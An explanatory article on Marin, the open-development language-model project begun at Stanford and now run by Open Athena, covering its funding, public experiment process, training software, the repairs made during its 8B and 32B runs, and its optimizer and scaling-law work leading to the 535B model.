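# Marin: the open lab, begun at Stanford, that trains language models in public

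## What Marin is, who pays for it, and how its public experiments work

Marin is a research project that trains large language models from scratch and publishes its plans, code, data, training logs and failed experiments as the work happens. David Hall and Percy Liang began it at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for a nonprofit called Open Athena. Its largest model so far, with 535 billion parameters, finished the main stage of its training on 5 November 2026, as Dial reported in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). The leading AI companies have stronger models, which they train in private.

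### How a language model is made

A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. These predictions depend on the model's parameters, or weights, a long list of numbers that start out random. To train the model, a computer runs it on a batch of passages, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. Then it moves on to the next batch. The learning rate sets how large each shift is.

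Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token. If the probability is one tenth, the loss is 2.30.

Marin's tutorial *Training a Language Model* describes a small example run that trains a model of about 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. Each batch holds 256 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the run takes 54,931 steps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations for this run. Researchers measure a run's compute in these operations, called FLOPs. The software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters from which training can resume.

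This long first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. In the cooldown, a late phase of pretraining, engineers lower the learning rate and often mix in better data. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions, reason or act as an agent.

Because large runs are expensive, developers try ideas on small models first. They fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results and use it to predict the loss of a bigger model. Marin's newer models also save compute because they are mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains many small sub-networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. In the 535-billion-parameter model, the router picks 8 of 384 experts, alongside two shared experts. Only about 23 billion parameters are used for each token, which is why the model's full name is Marin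 535B-A23B, where the A stands for "active".

### From Stanford to Open Athena

Hall and Liang started Marin at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which Liang directs. Hall recalled in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that their first goal was to match Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, with a model whose data and code were also public. The project launched publicly on 19 May 2025. Its first releases were an 8-billion-parameter base model and a version that follows instructions.

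That summer Marin trained a model with 32 billion parameters, and on most days one person kept the run going, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Hall has said that the project reached its limits in this period, with one full-time employee, borrowed infrastructure and whatever chips were free. Jeff Hammerbacher, the chief executive of Open Athena, offered to take Marin in, and the project moved there about three months after its public launch.

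A year later the full-time staff had grown from one to ten. For the 535B model, Larry Dial led the design and the training recipe, Will Held found most of the source data and ran the experiments that determined the data mixture, and Isaac Hodes kept the team focused on the questions it had to answer before launch. Marin had concentrated on pretraining until 2026, when Ben Feuer joined to work on post-training, as he recounts in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026). Hall missed the preparations for the 535B run because he was on a family holiday and then had chikungunya fever for weeks, so the others launched it without him. Hall wrote that this would have been impossible a year earlier.

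Some ties to Stanford remain. Liang is still an associate professor there, and Liang's university home page directs prospective research collaborators to the Marin community. The Google Cloud account behind Marin's main cluster is still named "hai-gcp-models", after Stanford's institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. According to Marin's internal guide, new developers should ask for access to that account. However, Open Athena now employs every engineer who works on Marin full-time.

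### Who pays

Marin's first chips came from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free use of TPUs, the processors Google designs for AI. Marin began with 512 v5e TPUs, which Hall remembers as a dramatic jump for the project. It later got access to a v4 cluster with 2,048 processor cores. Marin also used v4 chips to train Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion parameters that it released in October 2026. Hall's account doesn't include a dollar value for the donation.

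Open Athena pays the engineers. David Siegel, Jeff Hammerbacher, Mike Abbott and Jared Crooks founded it in 2024 to bring frontier AI capabilities to universities, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Hall attributes the growth in staff to backing from Hammerbacher and Siegel, who is Open Athena's chairman. Neither Hall nor the announcement gives a budget.

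In 2026, Marin gained a third donor, the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife. It gave Marin computing time on Nvidia GPUs, beginning with the 535B run. The announcement omits the size of the gift, but the hardware gives a rough idea. The run used 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems for a planned three months, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Each system holds 72 GPUs, so the plan came to 792 GPUs and about 1.7 million GPU-hours. The full gift is probably larger, since Hall describes it as support for a year of computing.

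Both compute donors have a commercial interest in the chips they are lending, since Google makes TPUs and Huang runs Nvidia. Google's developer blogs have also published two articles that present Marin's models as demonstrations of Google's hardware and software. This is a reason to discount the praise for the equipment a little, but not much reason to doubt Marin's training results, which anyone can check.

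### Open weights, open source, open development

People use "open" to mean different things in AI. Meta's Llama has open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run or modify the model, but Meta has not published the data and code that produced it. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is open source in Marin's sense of the term, because its weights, training code and data recipe are all public. (Some other definitions of open-source AI are less strict.) Marin practices open development, which means that it publishes plans, discussions, logs and failed experiments while the work is going on, and outsiders can take part.

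In the abstract of a talk at Princeton University, Liang argued that open weights are enough for reproducible work on safety and interpretability, a kind of "model forensics", while research on new architectures, training procedures and methods of data curation needs open source. Open development adds a record of the team's decisions, including which data sources it tried and dropped, which a finished data recipe doesn't show.

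### One experiment, from issue to result

Marin runs its experiments through GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. An "issue" is a numbered discussion thread, usually about a bug. A "pull request" is a proposed change to the code, which others can read and criticise before it is added.

Issue 845 is a typical small experiment. Converting a web page to plain text usually destroys its headings, lists and tables, but Markdown, a simple notation for formatting, preserves them. In issue 246, Marin had compared ways of converting web pages and concluded that keeping some of the formatting lowered the loss on Paloma, a standard set of test texts. In issue 845, it tested the idea on one source by including a Markdown version of Wikipedia in the cooldown and comparing the result with a control.

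Under Marin's guidelines, contributors first describe an experiment in an issue, including the planned change, the scale of the runs and the measurements they will use to judge the result. The issue also includes a hypothesis or goal, written before the run, which serves as a preregistration. Contributors then submit the code in a pull request, with a test small enough for a single local GPU and a dry run of the full experiment, so that reviewers can see the plan and its estimated cost before any money is spent on the full run. If the reviewers approve, the full experiment runs. Its measurements appear live on Weights & Biases, a service that plots training curves on public web pages, and the contributor posts the results and analysis in the original issue. The code stays in Marin's repository under its issue number. In the example from Marin's *Experiments*, the file exp934_hq_vs_pt.py belongs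 to issue 934.

The Markdown idea did not work. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, a public list of experiments with their conclusions, records "No major improvement compared to control" for issue 845. Issues 846 and 847 cover the same test on scientific papers and on question-and-answer pages from Stack Exchange, with the same result. Most labs would not publish three null results about text formatting, so another team with the same idea would have to repeat the experiments. Issue 621 covers a test of muP, a method for carrying training settings over from small models to large ones, which was judged "not worth it compared to our heuristic version". A note beside issue 596, on a filter for Stack Exchange pages, includes the comment "seems like a loose end".

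The record is incomplete. A script generates the list, which a person then edits, and it covers only experiments that produced at least one run or report. Some entries, such as issue 1237 on fine-tuning, link to a run but give no conclusion. The preregistration is also less strict than the term suggests. Authors need only state "a hypothesis or goal", so they can register an aim that no result could contradict, and they are supposed to update the issue's description as the experiment proceeds. For its largest runs, Marin has been stricter and made a numerical prediction of the final loss.

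The issue for a long run serves as a log of its progress. Marin trained its 8B model in phases with names like "adept-phoenix" and "monumental-jellyfish", and its Weights & Biases reports on those phases link to issue 600 for the narrative.

Outsiders can open issues and pull requests, and Marin set up a contest to attract them. The "speedrun" challenges entrants to train a model to a set level of quality as fast as possible, and a public leaderboard ranks the entries. The idea comes from an earlier contest around NanoGPT, a small teaching model. Because the target is fixed, an outsider's new architecture competes on the same terms as the staff's work, whatever the outsider's reputation. Marin's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face advertises the speedrun and invites people to contribute datasets. The contest seems to have lost prominence since then, because by late November 2026 the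 front page of Marin's documentation did not list it among the ways to get involved.

### The software

Most of Marin's training code is built on JAX, Google's Python library for numerical computing. A programmer writes the mathematics of a training step, and JAX's compiler turns the whole step into one optimised program and handles much of the work of spreading it over thousands of chips. Levanter, a training framework that Hall and Liang's group developed before Marin existed, runs on top of JAX.

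Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023), in *Levanter*, gave an example of the kind of mistake they wanted to prevent. A short program subtracts 128 correct answers from 128 predictions, but the predictions are stored in a table with 128 rows and one column, and the answers in a plain list. Numerical libraries automatically stretch both into a 128-by-128 grid, so the program subtracts every answer from every prediction. It then averages 16,384 differences instead of 128, and the model trains on a meaningless result without any error message. Levanter's companion library, Haliax, avoids this with named tensors. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and Haliax gives each of its axes a name, such as "batch", and lines up grids by those names instead of by position.

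Levanter is also meant to be bitwise deterministic, which means that the same configuration produces the same result down to the last binary digit, even if the run stops and restarts. Two design choices make this possible. JAX generates its "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting key, so a restarted job draws the same ones. Levanter's data store can also fetch any batch by its position in the sequence, so a job that stops after step 10,000 resumes with the text it would have read at step 10,001.

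Marin's *Executor framework* describes an experiment as a graph of steps from raw text to finished model, such as filtering, tokenizing and training. Each step writes its output to a folder whose name includes a hash, a short code that the software computes from the step's settings and everything the step depends on. If someone tightens a filter on the raw text, the hash changes for that step and every later one, so the new results go into new folders and cannot silently mix with the old. But the hash covers only the settings that the author has marked for versioning. In the newer interface shown in Marin's training tutorial, the training function has no default values for the model, optimizer, data or batch size, so the author must write each choice into the script, where a reader can find it.

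A scheduler called Iris decides where the jobs run. It manages several generations of TPU on Google's cloud, and Marin's *Training on Cloud GPUs* explains how Iris sends GPU jobs to clusters at CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia hardware. A single experiment can use TPUs or GPUs but not both, and a GPU job cannot read data that a TPU job prepared on Google's storage, so it has to prepare the data again. When hardware fails, the system restarts the job automatically. Hall reported in September 2026 that the team on call for the 535B run had not needed a pager.

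### What an outsider can repeat

Much of Marin's early computing was preemptible, meaning that Google could take the machines back in the middle of a run. This made runs harder to repeat exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Training adds up huge numbers of terms across many chips, and changing the number of chips generally changes the order.

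Sometimes a loss of machines changed the training recipe as well. According to Marin's retrospective on the 32B model, the run began on four TPU clusters with batches of 8,192 passages. When only three clusters were available, the team cut the batch size to 7,680, because 8,192 is not divisible by three. About 2,500 steps later, the team moved the run to different hardware and raised the batch size again. Marin recorded these changes, so another lab could follow the same schedule, but reproducing the model bit for bit would probably require the same machines at the same steps.

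*Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) reports that the 8B run stayed bit-for-bit reproducible across preemptions, even though it moved between types of TPU. This is an impressive result about restarts, but it doesn't show that a second lab, using its own hardware, would end up with an identical model. Marin identifies a training run by a fingerprint that leaves out the hardware, which allows for such differences. For most scientific purposes, a closely matching loss curve would be enough.

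The bigger obstacle is compute. Anyone with a laptop can install Marin, and its example repository includes a test run on a collection of tiny stories that takes under a minute on an ordinary processor. The smallest models in Delphi, Marin's suite for studying scaling laws, took 3 × 10¹⁸ operations each, which would take one Nvidia H100 GPU less than an hour at its theoretical peak. The tutorial's 1.4-billion-parameter model would take a machine with eight H100s about eight and a half hours at peak, and more like a day in practice. Larger jobs need a cluster. Only people the team has admitted can use Marin's own cluster, but others can install Iris on machines they own or rent.

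Almost no outsider could repeat the 535B model's training run. Its planned 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations would take the same eight GPUs almost eleven years at peak speed, and the weights alone, at two bytes each, would not fit in their memory. Outsiders can read the plan, inspect the code and follow the training curves, but until somebody with a comparable cluster repeats the run, they have to trust that the logs are accurate.

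## Training the 8B and 32B models, and repairing them midway

Marin trained its first two large models, released in 2025, by starting with a reasonable recipe and changing it during training as better data, more chips and new ideas arrived. Labs normally settle the data, learning rate and batch size in small experiments, then change as little as possible during the large run. The team called its approach the "Tootsie Roll" process, after an American sweet whose makers mix a little of each day's batch into the next.

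This method lets a small lab start before it is ready, and it doesn't waste the compute already used. The scientific drawback is that when the data, batch size and learning rate all change together, nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

### The 8B run in five phases

Marin chose a model of about 8 billion parameters because its first chips could not train anything larger in reasonable time, and it copied the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B. Marin's retrospective divides the run into five unplanned phases, each with an animal nickname.

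In the first phase, Kestrel, 92.6% of the text came from DCLM Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages that was then the best public dataset on standard benchmarks. The rest was code and mathematics. The team kept the learning rate high, at 0.001, but lowered it for 1,000 steps in every 10,000. A high learning rate makes the parameters fluctuate, which hides some of the model's progress, so lowering it briefly let the team see how good the model was.

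At step 200,000, Hall worried that the test losses were barely improving, and the team doubled the length of both the cycle and the dip. Loss then fell on test texts that resembled the training data, but it rose on others, including posts from Twitter and 4chan, because of a trivial formatting difference. Those test texts ended with a space, unlike the training texts, and the longer dips had led the model to give that ending an even lower probability.

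Ocelot began at 2.7 trillion tokens, when Marin got access to a larger TPU cluster. To make full use of the cluster, the team tripled the batch size to about 12.6 million tokens. This reduces the random noise in each update by a factor of √3, so they raised the learning rate by the same factor, to 0.0017. They also corrected a setting for how the model represents word order, which they had mistakenly carried over from Llama 2.

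By 3.78 trillion tokens, the DCLM text was running out, so the team began a cooldown called Jellyfish. Over the next trillion tokens, they lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak and mixed in better sources. The model then scored 65.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, compared with 66.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Marin could have stopped training there, but it still had the chips. In the fourth phase, Phoenix, it raised the learning rate back to its peak over 2,000 steps and switched to Nemotron-CC, a web collection from Nvidia. The team expected a large jump in the loss, but the jump was small, and the loss then settled slightly below its level before the cooldown. Phoenix ran until the model had trained on 11.1 trillion tokens in total, and made up about half of that training.

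When time ran short, Marin started its last cooldown, Starling. Marin lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak, and the run ended at 12.7 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the whole run took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Starling's data included the Markdown versions of Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange, though Marin's tests had found no major improvement from them. The team had noticed that an earlier checkpoint wrote worse Markdown than Llama did.

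### Which data to add at the end

Before the first cooldown, Marin had to find out which sources were better. It used a test called microannealing, which takes little compute. Engineers give a mostly trained model a short cooldown on a mix of 70% ordinary pretraining text and 30% text from the source being tested. The control's cooldown uses only ordinary text.

Adding "high-quality" sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers lowered the loss on similar text but did not improve scores on question-answering tasks, and usually hurt them. Marin's explanation is that benchmarks typically show the model a few solved questions before a new one, and the ordinary web contains plenty of quizzes and exercises in that form. Encyclopedias and papers contain few, so replacing 30% of the web text with them gives the model less practice with that format.

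To test this, the team added FLAN, a Google collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. A mix of 70% ordinary text, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text gave the best results. A mix of 70% ordinary text and 30% FLAN, with no high-quality text, did worse than the control.

A further experiment on science questions complicates this finding. In Marin's *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, rewriting science web pages as questions and answers raised scores on the science parts of MMLU by about two points over the control. Mixes with FLAN did worse on average than mixes without it. The question format seems to matter more than FLAN itself, at least when the questions are about the right subject. (The charts for these runs belong to a private project, so outsiders can read the conclusions but can't check the curves.)

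Marin's first cooldown departed from the lab's best recipe by leaving out FLAN, whose repetitive templates the team distrusted, and some synthetic mathematics problems. The team later called omitting the mathematics problems a mistake. In a side run that added both, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 50.9 to 61.1, but MMLU did not improve. The final cooldown included both, with FLAN at 3% of the mix.

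### Why the loss crept up

During Phoenix, Marin tried to turn a copy of the cooled-down model into an assistant that follows instructions. This went badly, even though the same recipe worked on Llama and Olmo. The team suspected that the first cooldown had stopped too early, since its final learning rate was close to the peak rate for Olmo 2. They cooled the copy for about 100 billion more tokens, to a tenth of that rate. It became easier to fine-tune, but its training loss fell at first and then slowly began to rise.

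The loss in an unstable run usually shoots up suddenly, so a slow rise was puzzling. Resetting the optimizer, the part of the software that turns gradients into parameter changes, did not help. Neither did removing weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. The team then guessed that the learning rate had fallen below some threshold, and repeated the cooldown with a higher final rate. Marin's *916 Tootsie Hypnotic Spoonbill* reports that the loss still rose at about the same point, or even a little earlier.

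The answer came when they logged the size of the weights and gradients in each part of the network. The output layer was exploding. This layer gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a score *xᵢ*, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and scores of 52, 51 and 50 give the same probabilities. The ordinary loss therefore does nothing to stop all the scores from drifting upwards together.

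The z-loss adds a penalty of α(ln Z)² to the training loss, and Marin set α to 0.0001. In the example, ln Z is 2.41 for the small scores, giving a negligible penalty of 0.0006. For the large scores, ln Z is 52.41 and the penalty is 0.27, which is enough to push them back down. With this penalty, the loss stopped rising. Marin's *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* shows this by plotting the same cooldown with and without the penalty.

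The comparison is good evidence that the fix works, but the cause of the problem is less clear. The output layer's weights exploded only after the learning rate had become very low, and the loss rose some time after that. Marin described the low learning rate as "interacting weirdly" with the layer's very large weights.

Marin's *ZLoss vs Not 1.4B* checks that the z-loss penalty did no harm elsewhere. It compares two pairs of smaller models, each trained on 42 billion tokens, and finds no visible effect on loss or test scores. Oddly, the z-loss made the output layer's weights larger, although it shrank those in the preceding scaling layer. Marin has since used z-loss by default.

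### How good the 8B model was

When Marin 8B Base was released in May 2025, it averaged 66.6 on 19 standard tests, against 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released ten months earlier. Marin scored higher on 14 tests, tied on two and scored lower on three. Google's article reports the 14 wins, and the figure of 16 that also circulates includes the ties. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 74.5 against 74.4 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Olmo 2 7B had a lower average than Marin, 64.9, but scored higher on GSM8K, with 67.6 against 61.3.

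Marin warned that many of these tests are "highly contaminated", meaning that their questions appear in the training data, including in DCLM, Nemotron-CC and Dolmino, the collection the Allen Institute made for Olmo 2's cooldown. Meta has reported contamination in Llama 3 as well, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Marin, but a lead of 1.3 points is too small to mean much. The result does show that Marin reached its first goal of roughly matching Llama 3.1 8B with public data and code.

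The instruction-following version was weaker. Marin fine-tuned the base model on 5.3 billion tokens of example answers, and the resulting model averaged 43.8 across ten tests. Llama 3.1 Tulu, which the Allen Institute made by post-training Meta's base model, averaged 50.0. Marin beat Meta's instruct model, which averaged 39.8, but only because Meta's model scored 0.6 on a coding test after failing to follow the strict answer template. Excluding that test and a mathematics test that was unfair to Olmo, Meta's model was slightly ahead. Fine-tuning also lowered Marin's MMLU score from 67.6 to 61.6. The model had no safety training.

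The two base models were about equal, so most of the gap to Tulu must come from post-training. Tulu went through preference training and reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning on examples. Marin's base model was also harder to fine-tune, and *Experiment 950* suggests a reason. The team trained three 1.4-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with different learning-rate schedules. The model that spent longest at a high rate had the largest weights by the end, and the same fine-tuning changed its behaviour less. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges open-ended answers, it averaged 0.57 out of 100, against 0.88 and 1.10 for the others. All three scores are close to zero and the repeated runs overlap, so this is weak evidence. But it fits the team's experience with the 8B model, where a much higher learning rate in fine-tuning had fixed many of the problems.

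### The 32B model and its loss spikes

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model was meant to be a larger copy of the 8B. Training had already started by the end of April 2025, when the team opened *Tootsie 32B*, a public log of the run. The run used the Phoenix data, a Llama-style architecture and batches of about 33 million tokens, and applied z-loss from the start.

The 32B's loss fell well, and for the same compute the model was far ahead of the 8B. But the loss occasionally spiked and then came back down. Such spikes are common in large runs, and many engineers tolerate them if the model recovers quickly. The 32B did recover, but it had many more spikes than the 8B, so the team looked for what came before each one.

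The team found that a spike usually followed an unusually large gradient, the quantity the optimizer uses to set the direction and size of each parameter update. The gradient's size was typically about 0.2, but the software only reduced it when it exceeded 1.0. At step 56,400, the team lowered this limit to 0.2, but the spikes continued.

Looking further back, the team saw that a large update, the change the optimizer makes to the parameters, preceded each large gradient. At around step 72,200 they began to clip updates too, reducing any that were more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128. They also added a rule, borrowed from Olmo's code, that skips such steps. These measures may have made the spikes milder, but they did not end them. The team accidentally switched off update clipping for a few thousand steps just before the worst trouble.

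Around step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the loss spiked. The spike, which Marin called the "Bad Spike" in its June 2025 account, was small in absolute terms, but the loss settled at a higher level than before.

The team first tried to save the run without changing the architecture. In an attempt nicknamed "necromancy", they rebuilt the optimizer's records from the last good checkpoint so that the clipping rule would have a sound history. Training was stable for a few thousand steps, and then the problem returned. They also replaced the optimizer, AdamW, with a newer one, Muon. The results looked excellent for a while, but then the loss began to climb steadily. The team had kept AdamW's learning-rate schedule to save time, so the failure is weak evidence of how a properly tuned Muon would have done.

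These attempts suggested that the problem lay in the model rather than the optimizer, and particularly in attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. For each token, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by an earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. It then converts the scores into weights with the same exponential formula as in the output layer.

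If two earlier tokens have scores of 2 and 1, they get 73% and 27% of the weight. If the queries and keys both grow tenfold during training, the scores become 200 and 100, and the first token gets practically all of the weight. A small change to the parameters can then move all of the attention from one token to another, and the loss jumps.

QK-Norm prevents this by rescaling every query and key to a standard size before multiplying them, so a tenfold growth has no effect. Marin added it to the damaged model at step 80,000, kept the other weights and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The loss rose at first because the attention layers had to adapt, but it recovered after about 10 billion tokens (the June account gives 6.5 billion), or roughly 300 steps. The spikes disappeared.

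"Necromancy" is a rough control because it started from the same troubled run and relapsed without QK-Norm. So QK-Norm, rather than the restart, very probably fixed the problem. A 32B model may not always need it, though. Meta appears to have trained much larger Llama models without it, and Marin's own trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters had been smooth. The team had left it out because of those trials and the success of the 8B, a decision Marin attributes to "hubris" in its retrospective.

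### Two faults in the first cooldown

At step 160,000 Marin began a cooldown called Bison, modelled on Starling. The resulting model did well on most tests but scored 54.7 on GSM8K, almost 22 points below Olmo 2 32B. When the team worded the prompts differently, the score looked much more reasonable.

The cause was contamination. The mathematics data from Dolmino included a file with GSM8K's test questions. Marin had changed its software to drop the file, but the cluster still held a copy of the data processed before the change, and the run used that copy.

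Training on the test questions would normally raise a score, but the contaminated copies contained plain solutions, while the worked solutions in the standard test prompt have calculator notes, such as <<16-7=9>>, after each sum. The model had learned the questions without these notes, so it assigned the standard prompt a very low probability, and this seems to have spoiled its answers. The 8B model's last cooldown also used Dolmino's mathematics data, so its GSM8K score may have a similar problem.

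The other fault appeared near step 190,000. The training loss shifted to a new level and stayed there, but the loss on separate test texts didn't change. A damaged model would have done worse on both, so the training data must have changed, although nobody had changed the mix.

The culprit was the shuffle. A training set is usually stored source by source, and the software has to mix it so that each batch resembles the whole. Levanter did this with a formula, reading passage number

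p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

at position x, where N is the number of passages and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. If a and N have no common factor, the formula reaches every passage exactly once. It also needs no stored list.

An unlucky value of a leaves long stretches of similar text together. Suppose there are 100 passages, with web pages at 0 to 49 and code at 50 to 99, and the batch size is 10. With a = 3 and b = 7, the first batch is passages 7, 10, 13 and so on up to 34, all of them web pages. The second runs from 37 to 64 and is half code. The third, from 67 to 94, is all code, and the fourth is nine-tenths web pages. With a = 37 and the same b, the first batch is 7, 44, 81, 18, 55, 92, 29, 66, 3 and 40, which is six web pages and four pieces of code.

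Marin replaced it with a Feistel network, a scrambling method from cryptography. It writes the position in binary, splits the digits in half and repeatedly mixes the halves using fixed keys. Each position still leads to exactly one passage, which the software can still compute on demand, but neighbouring positions now lead to passages that are far apart.

The team went back to step 160,000 and ran the cooldown again under the name Mantis, with the new shuffle and a different mathematics collection. Both faults went away. The discarded cooldown had used 1.07 trillion tokens, about a sixth as many as the 6.4 trillion used to train the finished model.

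### How good the 32B model was

Marin's model card compares the result with other base models of the time:

| Base model | Released | Average of 19 tests | MMLU | HumanEval (code) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B, first cooldown | – | 63.0 | 72.9 | 29.3 | 54.7 | 10.4 |
| Marin 32B, final | October 2025 | 65.2 | 74.7 | 42.7 | 69.1 | 15.3 |
| Olmo 2 32B | March 2025 | 63.2 | 71.9 | 23.8 | 76.4 | 12.7 |
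| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 65.1 | 75.3 | 17.6 | 82.0 | 25.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | September 2024 | 68.1 | 80.8 | 48.8 | 89.3 | 36.3 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | August 2025 | 68.6 | 77.9 | 59.2 | 84.1 | 68.3 |

Marin beat Olmo 2, the only other model here with public data and training code, on 14 of the 19 tests. Whether it beat Google's Gemma 3 depends on the choice of tests. Marin won 9 of these 19, but 24 of the 42 in a larger set that appeared on Google's blog in December 2025. By then the Allen Institute had released Olmo 3 32B, which tied with Marin in overall win rate and was clearly better at mathematics and code.

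Mathematics was the clear weakness. Cleaning the data raised the GSM8K score by 14 points, but every rival in the table still scored higher. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Marin scored 15.3 and Nvidia's much smaller model scored 68.3. Nvidia's choice of training data probably accounts for much of its lead. Contamination can't explain the gap, since the Marin team had no reason to think that MATH was affected.

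### What outsiders contributed

Liang posted the 32B's spiky loss curve in public about a month before the team added QK-Norm. Some people replied that the run was doomed, while others, including several whom the team trusted, thought it was probably fine. Marin credits six people by name for advice on the spikes, among them Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute. Soldaini suggested the rule for skipping bad steps, which helped a little.

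The cure for the spikes was QK-Norm. Olmo's developers and Google DeepMind, among others, had already reported that it protects large models against them, and Marin's team knew this before the run began. Marin's own staff, rather than outsiders, also found the cooldown faults, even though the code and data recipe were public. The team needed the detailed logs to make these repairs, but the logs would have been just as useful to them if kept private.

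Other developers benefited more from the publicity. In a 2025 article on whether to use QK-Norm, the blogger Mukherjee noted that some recent models work without it, but cited Hall's public thread about the 32B run as the most striking evidence that developers can't count on that.

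## Forecasting a run before starting it, up to the 535B model

Hall later wrote that the team had "yolo'd the hypers" for the 32B model, meaning it chose the training settings without testing them first. Since the move to Open Athena, Marin settles the recipe in small runs, then publishes the loss it expects from the large run before starting it. If the actual loss drifts from the forecast, the team knows early that something is wrong.

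### Choosing an optimizer

A better optimizer reaches the same loss with less data. Researchers have proposed many optimizers that they say are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice, but few labs have adopted them.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of about 130, 300 and 520 million parameters, then tried the leading ones at 1.2 billion. The training runs used one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes roughly the best use of a fixed compute budget.

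Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the reported gains came from unequal tuning. The best values for settings such as the learning rate and weight decay differ between optimizers. Lion, for example, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1. Many earlier papers had compared a new optimizer with AdamW at a learning rate copied from GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues changed only that learning rate, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that is "twice as fast" as badly tuned AdamW may therefore be no improvement.

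To make the comparison fair, they tuned each optimizer in the same way. They varied one setting at a time, holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the settings until no change met that threshold. They measured speed by the number of training tokens needed to reach a given loss. If a new optimizer reaches some loss after 10 billion tokens, and AdamW's fitted curve reaches it after 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

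No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. Their speedup over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, where Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's (67.0 against 67.2). The fitted curves predicted that Muon would do slightly worse at 7 billion parameters, although this is a long extrapolation from 16 runs.

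A follow-up offered a remedy. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, started from the fact that modern networks rescale the numbers passing between layers, so doubling all the weights in a matrix often leaves the output unchanged. But a step of a given size then turns the larger matrix less. Weight decay controls the size of the matrix only indirectly, so the real speed of learning depends on several settings at once. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the size instead:

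W′ = R · N(W − ηR · N(u)), where N(X) = X / ‖X‖

Here W is the weight matrix, u is the update from Adam or Muon, η is the learning rate, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of X's squared entries, and R is the initial value of ‖W‖. For example, if W starts as a matrix with just two entries, (3, 4), then R is 5. With η = 0.1 and an update pointing along (0, 1), the step leads to (3, 3.5). Its length is now less than 5, so Hyperball scales it back up to 5, giving about (3.25, 3.80).

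At 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more data to match Muon with Hyperball, and about 10% more to match ordinary Muon. Hyperball's steadier learning rate is more useful for forecasting than these data savings. As networks grew from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed by a factor of at most 1.4 with Hyperball and by two to four without it, so Hyperball settings from a small model are still nearly right for a large one. *HyperTransfer* (2026) shows that ordinary optimizers and their Hyperball versions can be made to follow each other's loss curves, so the benefit probably comes from easier control of the step size rather than from reaching solutions that AdamW can't.

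### Delphi and the scaling curve

Marin tested its forecasting on the Delphi models, which it released in May 2026. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls with compute along a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. To extend that line, a team first has to find the best model it can train at each compute budget.

At each compute budget, Marin trained models of different sizes and adjusted the amount of data to keep the total compute the same. One of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on 7 billion tokens with a budget of 3 × 10²⁰ operations. A model half as large could have trained on twice as much text for the same compute. Models that are too large train on too little text, and models that are too small cannot make full use of theirs, so plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped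 curve, with the best loss for that budget at the bottom. Marin repeated this for budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards and fitted its scaling law to the results.

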